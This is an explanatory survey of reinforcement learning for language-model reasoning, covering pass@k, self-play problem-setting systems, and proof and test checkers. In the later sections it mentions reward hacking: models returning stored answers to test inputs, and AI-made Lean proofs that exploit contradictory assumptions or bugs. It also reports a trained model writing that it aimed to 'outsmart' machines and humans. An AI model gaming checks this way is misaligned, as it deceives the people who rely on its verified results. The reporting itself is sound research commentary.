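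DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to the same problem and compares them with one another. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 solutions out of 16 are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

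When a language model cannot solve a problem, the checker has no correct answer to reward. Self-play in Go avoids this because even a game between beginners has a winner to reward.

### What repeated attempts can show

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the pass@k of a whole set of problems is the average over the set.

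| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.03% |

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts often contains no success to reward, but training can return to the problem until a group contains one. If the success rate is one in a million, the model would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, so in practice reinforcement learning never starts.

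Researchers use pass@k with a large k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. But a model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 8 percent of the time, so 256 failures don't show that the model can't solve the problem. The measure can also mislead in the other direction. Training that raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1 to 1 percent lifts pass@256 from 23 to 92 percent, which looks like a new ability even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

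Training can also raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5.5 percent and its average pass@256 is 96 percent. Training then raises its success rate on A to 90 percent, but favours a method that rarely works on B, where its success rate falls to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises to 45 percent, while average pass@256 falls to 51 percent.

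### The dispute over what RLVR adds

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this second pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After RLVR, the models did much better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, their base models caught up and usually overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems for strong American school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

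A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve a given problem within 256 attempts about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model got six of these AIME problems right that they could judge clearly, and it had at least one sound solution for five of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is close to impossible.

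In their longest experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. If we treat the original model with 256 attempts and a perfect checker as the amplified model, we can measure how much of its advantage training absorbed. Before training, a single attempt at a training problem succeeded 9.9 percent of the time, and at least one of 256 attempts succeeded 67.2 percent of the time. Training raised the single-attempt rate to 42.5 percent, which closed 57 percent of the gap. On similar problems that the model had not trained on, it closed 31 percent of the gap.

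That is a large gain for one round, but a second round would have a lower target. Given 256 attempts, the trained model solved only 64.3 percent of the training problems, so the amplified model had become slightly worse.

Yue and colleagues also tested a model of the same size that had learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given, so lack of capacity in the network was not the cause. They suspect that exploration is the bottleneck. There are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on habits from pretraining to produce anything sensible, and most departures from those habits yield nonsense, which earns no reward.

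*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues), both from October 2026, repeated the comparison on newer models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after ordinary RLVR.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9 → 42.5 | 67.2 → 64.3 (256 attempts) | Yue and colleagues |
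| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, not used in training | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 (256) | Yue and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME, 2022 to 2025 | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 (256) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME, 2022 to 2025 | 19.8 → 28.3 | 68.3 → 66.8 (256) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | BoxNet, a planning task | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 (1,024) | Cheng and colleagues |

BoxNet, in the last row, is the exception. The base model rarely solves BoxNet puzzles, but after training on mathematics problems alone, it could solve many more of them. In mathematics, the same model usually became more accurate but could solve a narrower range of problems.

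ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, had already reported gains of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt they gave it, and it gained most where the original was weakest. However, their starting model had already learned from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

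Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Standard mathematics and programming tests don't meet the first condition, because pretraining text is full of such problems, and problems that are far too hard don't meet the second.

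Cheng and colleagues attribute both outcomes to changes in how often a model uses each strategy. They compared Qwen3-14B's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 solutions per question before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier ones. In one programming question, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is much faster. These strategies may not be new to the model, since one that the base model uses 1 percent of the time would be missing from 16 samples 85 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems it can solve in a given number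 of attempts.

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing rewards on hard problems. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 to 43 problems that it rarely or never solved. The model trained on a teacher model's solutions to these, then went through ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of competition problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. The five base models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in a total of 538 cases, and the method made 226 of these solvable.

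This is not a closed loop, because it relies on a teacher. A few dozen solutions are very little data, but they contain exactly what the model could not find by itself. The starting scores are also puzzling. Qwen3-8B solved 23 percent of AIME 2024 problems and 12 percent of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' tests the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68 percent of a larger set that included both years. A tight limit on answer length or formatting problems might explain the low scores, and fixing either would look like a gain in reach. Plain RLVR raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, so its average result doesn't mean that it had no effect.

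### Four percent of the words

To find where a trained model's choices matter, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B's base model and its RLVR-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write each solution, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens (fragments of text) differed, they used the trained model's. They did this for about 4 percent of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical solution. The mixture solved 18.4 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 10.0 percent for the base model and 19.3 percent for the trained one, so the replacements recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training.

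Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 percent of the improvement. The rest was harder to reproduce. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that inserted "Wait" at set places made the base model perform worse. Where the two models' token choices differed, using the base model's own most likely token helped much less than using the trained model's.

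RLVR may teach a model a lot even though the base model can write 96 percent of a good solution, because choosing the right token at the right place can be most of the skill. Similarly, a chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may play far better without having known any of those moves. The borrowed tokens also changed the rest of the solution and nearly doubled the average length.

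The experiment is evidence against the view that RLVR only sharpens a model, meaning that it only makes the model give the answers it already rated most probable. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that favours those answers and needs no training. The method recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain from training on MATH-500, depending on the model, and produced no consistent gain on AIME.

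With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems, against 61.4 percent for the trained model and 61.6 percent for the base model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Some of the reach that RLVR removes can therefore be recovered without giving up the accuracy, although running two models at once takes a lot of compute. According to the paper, these results do not establish whether RLVR creates solutions that the base model could never have written.

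Better answers need not come from better written reasoning either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on the reasoning it wrote first. Where that reasoning was of little use to either the model or an outside reader, training the model to answer immediately worked about as well. On those puzzles the model had learned to work out the answer internally, which is the kind of absorption the second premise requires.

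### From small models to the frontier

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and runs of a few hundred steps. The leading companies train larger models for much longer. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Yue and colleagues explicitly left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

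No model of any size can learn from a reward it never receives, but the difficulty at which rewards run out depends on the model's size. A stronger base model solves more of the hard problems once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, and training can work on each of those. The small-model results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning runs short of rewards on the hardest problems, but we can't infer much from them about how hard a problem has to be before this happens to a frontier model.

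Frontier AI systems can go beyond what people had worked out, since they have proved new theorems (see the section on mathematics and code). We can't tell from those proofs how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger pretraining runs or long searches at the time of use.

### Training curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how far reinforcement learning takes a model. They used mostly a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, and set 1,000 of the problems aside for testing. The share of test answers that were correct followed an S-shaped curve,

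R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computation spent so far, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the plateau. C_mid is the computation that brings half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.61, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 hours. The score is 0.455 after 2,000 hours, 0.582 after 20,000 and 0.607 after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in hours adds nearly 13 percentage points and the second adds 2.5.

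When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run, the formula closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours. A developer can therefore often use the first half of a run to predict the results of the second.

The plateau depended heavily on how the training was done. Because of rounding errors, the software that generates answers and the software that adjusts the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Calculating the last layer more precisely in both raised the estimated plateau of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the model's size or the problems it trained on. A different formula for the update also raised the plateau substantially. Several other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly affected how fast the model reached it.

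Model size matters as well. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters at a time, reached a higher plateau. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that it matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

Pretraining also affects the ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted plateaus to ten runs of very small models, each with 20 million parameters. The plateaus ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss accounted for 90 percent of the variation between them, so models of the same size can have very different ceilings. If the same holds for large models, a developer who cannot add parameters could still raise the ceiling with better pretraining, though that would usually require more human text.

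*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reports that the training data, the quality of the checker and the model's design affect the level of the plateau, while the update formula affects only how fast the model approaches it. The claim about the update formula conflicts with what Khatri and colleagues measured. The review also describes an alternative law without a plateau, from a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues. Under this law, each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by a constant factor that depends on the size of the model. An S-curve and a steady decline can look alike over part of a run, so any estimate of a plateau beyond the measurements depends partly on which formula the researchers chose.

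Later work has made such forecasts more useful, but this uncertainty remains. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the optimal model size grows as a power of the training compute, so a developer with a growing budget does better by enlarging the model than by training the old one indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues derive both curve shapes from their account of how models choose strategies, and find that the curves' accuracy in predicting later progress varies with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

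None of these plateaus measures how much a network of a given size can hold, because a curve can level off either when the model reaches its capacity or when it can learn nothing more from its training problems. Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and their runs repeated the same problems many times. As a model improves, it solves more of those problems on every attempt, and it learns as little from a group of 16 correct answers as from a group of 16 wrong ones.

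## Models that set their own problems

An opponent in self-play gets harder to beat as the model improves, but a fixed list of exam questions stays equally hard. Once a model has mastered the list, it needs new problems.

GRPO learns nothing when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

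1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) proves that the average strength of the training signal, measured by the squared scores in a group, is proportional to the probability that the group is mixed, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. The signal is strongest on average when the model solves the problem half the time, but problems can be useful over a wide range of difficulty. With eight attempts per problem, 99 percent of groups are mixed at a success rate of 50 percent, and 83 percent are mixed at 20 or 80 percent. At 1 or 99 percent, only 8 percent are mixed.

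In proposer-solver training, a language model writes the problems and solves them. The problems must get harder as the solver improves, and training requires a source of correct answers.

### Absolute Zero: problems that Python can mark

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the programming language Python to supply the answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list returns 6 when given [1, 2, 4]. Hiding the program, the input or the output produces three kinds of task.

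- **Deduction.** The model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The model sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Here [6] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 4], because Python runs the program on the model's answer and checks only the result.
- **Induction.** The model sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests it on further inputs that the model hasn't seen.

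One language model both proposes and solves. Each step of training runs as follows.

1. A prompt shows the model some of its earlier problems and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the problem, which goes into the store.
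3. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python marks the attempts.
4. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for problems of suitable difficulty.

If r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

If the model attempts each problem eight times, the proposer earns nothing for a problem that the model solves every time or never. It earns 0.5 for a problem solved four times and 0.875 for one solved once, so the formula favours problems that the model can barely solve. As the model improves, the reward for the same problem falls to 0.5 and eventually to zero, so the proposer has to move on to harder ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on the same effect to train models that answer questions with a search engine.

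The proposer doesn't need to know the answers to its own problems. For example, it can easily write a program that rearranges a list in twenty steps, even though the result is hard to predict without running the program. Running it gives the correct answer, so the model can learn from problems it cannot yet solve, just as the rules of Go determine the winner even when neither player fully understands the game.

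Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model, on standard code and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although this training used only code. Larger models gained more, with the average rising by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. On tasks like those in training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to level off.

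Ordinary instruction tuning would probably have produced some of this improvement. The plain version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.8 percent after Absolute Zero training, while its developer's instruction-tuned version, trained without Absolute Zero, scores 46.7 percent.

Training the proposer also made surprisingly little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain model's average score fell by 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, which suggests that variety contributed more than finely adjusted difficulty. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the proposer untrained.

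### R-Zero: the majority answer in place of the truth

Python can run a program, but it can't mark a word problem in English unless someone supplies the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the answer key with a vote. They started with two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

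1 − 2 · |p̂ − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1 before the penalty, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The solver trains to give the majority answer to these, and the next round begins.

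The table shows the average score in percent on seven mathematics tests, for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The smallest model peaked after that round and the largest after the third, so greater size delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

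Huang, Yu and colleagues checked answers against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. The questions had become harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 59 percent of that round's questions right, but only 47 percent of the third round's. Over the same rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. Problems must get harder to stay useful, but this makes answers chosen by majority vote less reliable. Absolute Zero avoids this trade-off because Python runs a difficult program as accurately as an easy one.

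### How the loops break down

Training on a majority vote can reinforce a popular error, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, and the reward rises as this happens. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and in ten attempts a solver answers 12 four times, 15 three times and other numbers three times. Training makes 12 more likely, until the solver gives it nine times out of ten. Its reward has then more than doubled, while its chance of being right has fallen from 30 percent to at most 10 percent.

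Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, but later it favoured confident mistakes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* raises the same concern about several rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. These rewards bring early gains, but the model may settle on fixed and often wrong answers.

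A model can also repeat old problems while appearing to produce new ones. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, asked GPT-4o whether R-Zero's new questions were equivalent to questions from earlier rounds. The share judged equivalent rose from 71 to 84 percent, even though R-Zero's own measure of repetition was falling. That measure only compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it misses repeats from earlier rounds. It also treats a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both need the same two equations.

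R-Diverse uses a coding model to turn each question into a short program with neutral variable names, so that the two puzzles look alike. The challenger then loses reward for questions that resemble any from earlier rounds. Old questions also make up 30 percent of the solver's training set. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 52.6 percent over five rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and fell back to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost where it began. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2 to 56.5. R-Diverse was still improving when the runs ended, so its limit is unknown. Even then, GPT-4o judged 53 percent of its new questions to be repeats.

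A 2026 position paper argues that self-play advances only when new problems carry information that the model can learn. Novelty alone doesn't guarantee that. Finzi and colleagues' models could learn nothing from the cellular automaton rule 30, although its output looks endlessly varied. Similarly, the puzzles about chickens and cars have new wording but add nothing once a model can solve that kind of puzzle. Problems that the model solves about half the time can also teach it little, since the theorem about mixed groups covers only the strength of the training signal and not the value of what the model learns.

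R-Zero's questions also drift. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* that the variety of word pairs in the questions fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but mainly because the questions became extremely long, and long texts contain more distinct word pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder to answer, but they didn't require deeper reasoning.

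An exact checker does not prevent this kind of failure. In *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, a proposer set arithmetic puzzles that a simple rule could mark. It soon proposed only one hard type of puzzle, and the solver reached 40.5 percent accuracy, compared with 59.0 percent when trained on a fixed set. The experiment was small and gave the proposer only a weak incentive for variety, but it shows that problems can stop being useful even when every answer is marked correctly.

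*Survive or Collapse* compares the two safeguards and finds that a strict filter on which tasks enter training kept self-play stable under every reward tested, including one based on self-agreement. Without the filter, none of these rewards prevented collapse. When the solver still learned from its own agreement, giving the proposer access to the true answers sped up the collapse, because the proposer concentrated training on clean tasks that quickly led the solver to a consistent but wrong pattern. R-Zero's filter, which checks only agreement, gives much weaker protection than running the code.

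### A little human guidance

Yu, Liang and colleagues tried to stop the drift with a small sample of human data. Their method, R-Few, draws on 1 or 5 percent of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, limited to those it currently answers correctly 30 to 70 percent of the time.

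With 5 percent of the data, about 11,600 examples, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7 percent on nine tests of mathematics and general knowledge. R-Zero reached 53.7 percent, and a model trained on the full set reached 56.0. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 50.7, well below the 54.3 of the same-sized model trained on the full set. Question length and variety stayed steady during training.

Documents can serve a similar purpose. SPICE, which Yu, Liang and colleagues include in their comparison, takes its questions and answers from a large collection of them. It scored 51.4 percent with the 4-billion-parameter model, slightly more than R-Few, and 55.4 percent with the larger one. Both methods bring in material from outside the loop, as Schaul's condition of broad coverage would suggest. But R-Few uses new human data in the ordinary sense, so its success is evidence that a loop can run on much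 less of that data, not that it can run without any.

### Setting the difficulty directly

R-Zero finds suitable questions by writing many and discarding most of them. Yu, Chen and Tan's system, LURE, instead uses environments that come with their own problem generator, an exact checker and a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The proposer learns where on the scale to place the next tasks, and the generator fills in the details. The proposer's reward is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repeating the same type of task. The first term is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

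In a comparison of R-Zero and LURE, R-Zero used 1,152 attempts to test 144 candidate tasks and kept 36. LURE trained on all 144, which reduced the attempts per training task from 40 to 8. The proposer could also make tasks easier as well as harder. Its first tasks were too hard, so it made later ones easier.

One of the three environments, PhantomWiki, generates questions about the relationships in invented families. After eight rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on these questions rose from 25.0 to 65.8 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for R-Zero and 43.3 percent for ordinary training on a curated set of tasks. Removing the learned proposer lowered the average over the three environments by 10.6 points, so learning to set problems mattered far more here than in Absolute Zero.

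The ability hardly transferred to other tasks. Scores on logic puzzles rose from 11.6 to 16.9 percent, but scores on following detailed instructions fell slightly, from 63.0 to 61.2. The average across nine other tests rose by 0.6 points. A difficulty scale can make family trees arbitrarily complex, but it is limited to the kinds of problem its designers included.

Flawed tests can inflate scores in this field. In the same study, an R-Zero model appeared to solve 68 percent of a sample of logic puzzles until the researchers discovered that one of the prompts contained the solution. Without the solution in the prompt, the model solved 6 percent. The figures above come from the corrected tests.

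### Explorer-Zero: long tasks with partial credit

Tasks that take dozens of actions are hard to set and to learn from. A proposer that has only read a description of an environment often can't tell what is possible there, and a solver that fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that never started. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli et al., 2026) addresses both problems by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it.

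The proposer first explores the environment, then writes a task and performs it. In a simulated house, for example, it might find an apple, wash it and put it in the fridge. After each part, the system saves the state of the environment, and the last saved state defines success. The solver starts from the same situation and sees only the written task. Its reward is 1 if it finishes in that final state, and otherwise the share of saved states it reached. If the proposer recorded three parts, a solver that finds and washes the apple but leaves it on the table gets two-thirds. The proposer gets the highest reward for tasks the solver completes half the time, with a bonus for recording parts and for using different kinds of action.

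Partial credit matters most when success is rare. If the solver completes a task 1 percent of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92 percent of the time, and a pass-or-fail reward then gives the solver nothing to learn from. Suppose the task has three parts that each earn credit, and a failed attempt is equally likely to complete none, one or two of them. The chance that eight failed attempts all earn the same credit is about 1 in 2,200, so the solver nearly always has a better attempt to learn from.

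Liu, Belli and colleagues tested the system in ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and AppWorld (simulated phone and web applications). In AppWorld, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 29.5 percent of tasks when the proposer wrote them without exploring, 45.8 percent when it explored first, and 59.7 percent when the solver also received partial credit. Partial credit helped most on tasks that needed many dependent steps.

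The proposer has to reach each goal itself, so unlike Absolute Zero's proposer, it can't set a task it is entirely unable to solve. But it can describe a goal that it reached while exploring and would struggle to reach again on request.

### What people still supply

All of these systems begin with a pretrained model, and people chose the type of problem and wrote the prompts that ask for it.

| System | What decides that an answer is right | What people supplied besides the pretrained model |
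|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Three task formats, safety filters and one trivial program |
| R-Zero | Majority of the solver's answers | The choice of mathematics and a question format |
| R-Diverse | Majority of the solver's answers | The same, plus two ready-made models for comparing questions |
| R-Few | Majority answers and human answers | Roughly 2,300 to 11,600 questions with answers |
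| LURE | A checker for each environment | Three environments with problem generators and difficulty scales |
| Explorer-Zero | Match with a saved state | Simulated environments and rules for comparing states |

Building the environments can take a lot of work. Liu, Belli and colleagues note that AppWorld's creators spent five months producing its data. Proof checkers allow a similar set-up for theorems, as the section on mathematics and code describes. J-Zero extends this set-up to open-ended tasks by using a learned judge, a type of reward covered in the section on training signals.

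Zhao and colleagues concluded that Absolute Zero training still needs oversight. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw such passages only occasionally and did not establish what caused them.

### Comparison with human-written problems

The fairest comparison is between models that share a starting model and differ in whether people wrote the problems they trained on. The table gives scores in percent. For Absolute Zero, the last column shows the score of the best competing model trained from the same starting model.

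| System | Starting model | Test | Before | Self-set problems | Human-written or curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Code and mathematics | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Code and mathematics | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | Nine tests | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.0 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | Qwen3-8B-Base | Nine tests | 49.9 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
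| LURE | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PhantomWiki | 25.0 | 65.8 | 43.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 |
| Explorer-Zero | Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| Explorer-Zero | Qwen3-30B-A3B | AppWorld | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 |

Zhao and colleagues report that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier 7-billion-parameter model by 1.8 points, 50.4 to 48.6. But the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5, and when Absolute Zero starts from the same version as the earlier model, it scores 1.8 points lower. Its best score on mathematics alone was 39.1 percent, against 45.8 percent for a model trained on 484,000 human-selected examples. LURE has a large lead only on the kind of task it was trained on, and R-Few had human help. In AppWorld, the gap between Explorer-Zero and training on human tasks is about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

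Training a small model on self-set problems has sometimes matched or beaten training it on human-written ones on particular tests. The best models trained on human-written problems are much larger and had far more training, and none of these systems has passed them. R-Diverse's 8-billion-parameter model solves 12 percent of AIME 2025 problems in a single attempt, down from 17 percent before training.

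The best results came from training on model-generated problems first and human ones second. Training on human tasks after Explorer-Zero gave a success rate of 69.2 percent on AppWorld, compared with 62.7 percent for human tasks alone, and 63.3 percent on ScienceWorld, compared with 49.6 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model that went through R-Zero before training on human-labelled mathematics scored 3.7 points higher than one that skipped R-Zero. The Explorer-Zero models had 200 extra training steps, which may explain part of their improvement.

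## Mathematics and code, where answers can be checked exactly

Absolute Zero's Python puzzles are of little interest except as training material. But computers can also check proofs that mathematicians have sought for decades and programs that people rely on. Outside games, mathematics and code are therefore the best test of the third premise, that the checker stays right on problems beyond human ability.

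### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The check is mechanical, and the same rules apply to a school exercise and to a proof too long for anyone to read. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this check is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

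The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so if a translator forgets to require that a, b and c be positive, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Lean would then accept a one-line disproof of something labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem". Ordinary formulas can also mean something different in Lean, which defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and 1/0 as 0.

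A statement can also be too easy to prove if its assumptions contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Jason Rute warned that an AI could make a worthless proof look believable by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem or by exploiting a bug in Lean, though he said such cases had been rare. He also advised against adding axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because each one makes the result much harder to trust.

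Checking by Lean eliminates invalid proofs, but a model can still make things up when it translates the problem into Lean, so *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) goes too far when it says that this checking completely eliminates hallucinations. An expert has to read the translated statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

### What program tests guarantee

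Tests check a program only on the inputs someone chose. If the tests for a sorting program use only [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4], a program that sorts correctly but deletes repeated numbers will pass. More tests help, but only slowly. A set of 100 random tests has a 37 percent chance of missing a bug that affects 1 percent of inputs, and a 90 percent chance of missing one that affects one input in 1,000.

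Training makes this worse, because it rewards any program that passes the tests. A model may learn to recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. This error is systematic, so running the same tests again will not reveal it.

Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof that the program meets a specification for every possible input. The program can still be wrong if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

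### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). The state is what remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a line of Lean that simplifies a goal or breaks it into parts. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left.

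1. The network first learned from text and code, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
3. A tree search tried to prove or disprove each statement. When a tactic split a goal into parts, the search had to prove all of them, so it rated the split by its hardest part.
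4. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, and then guided the next searches.

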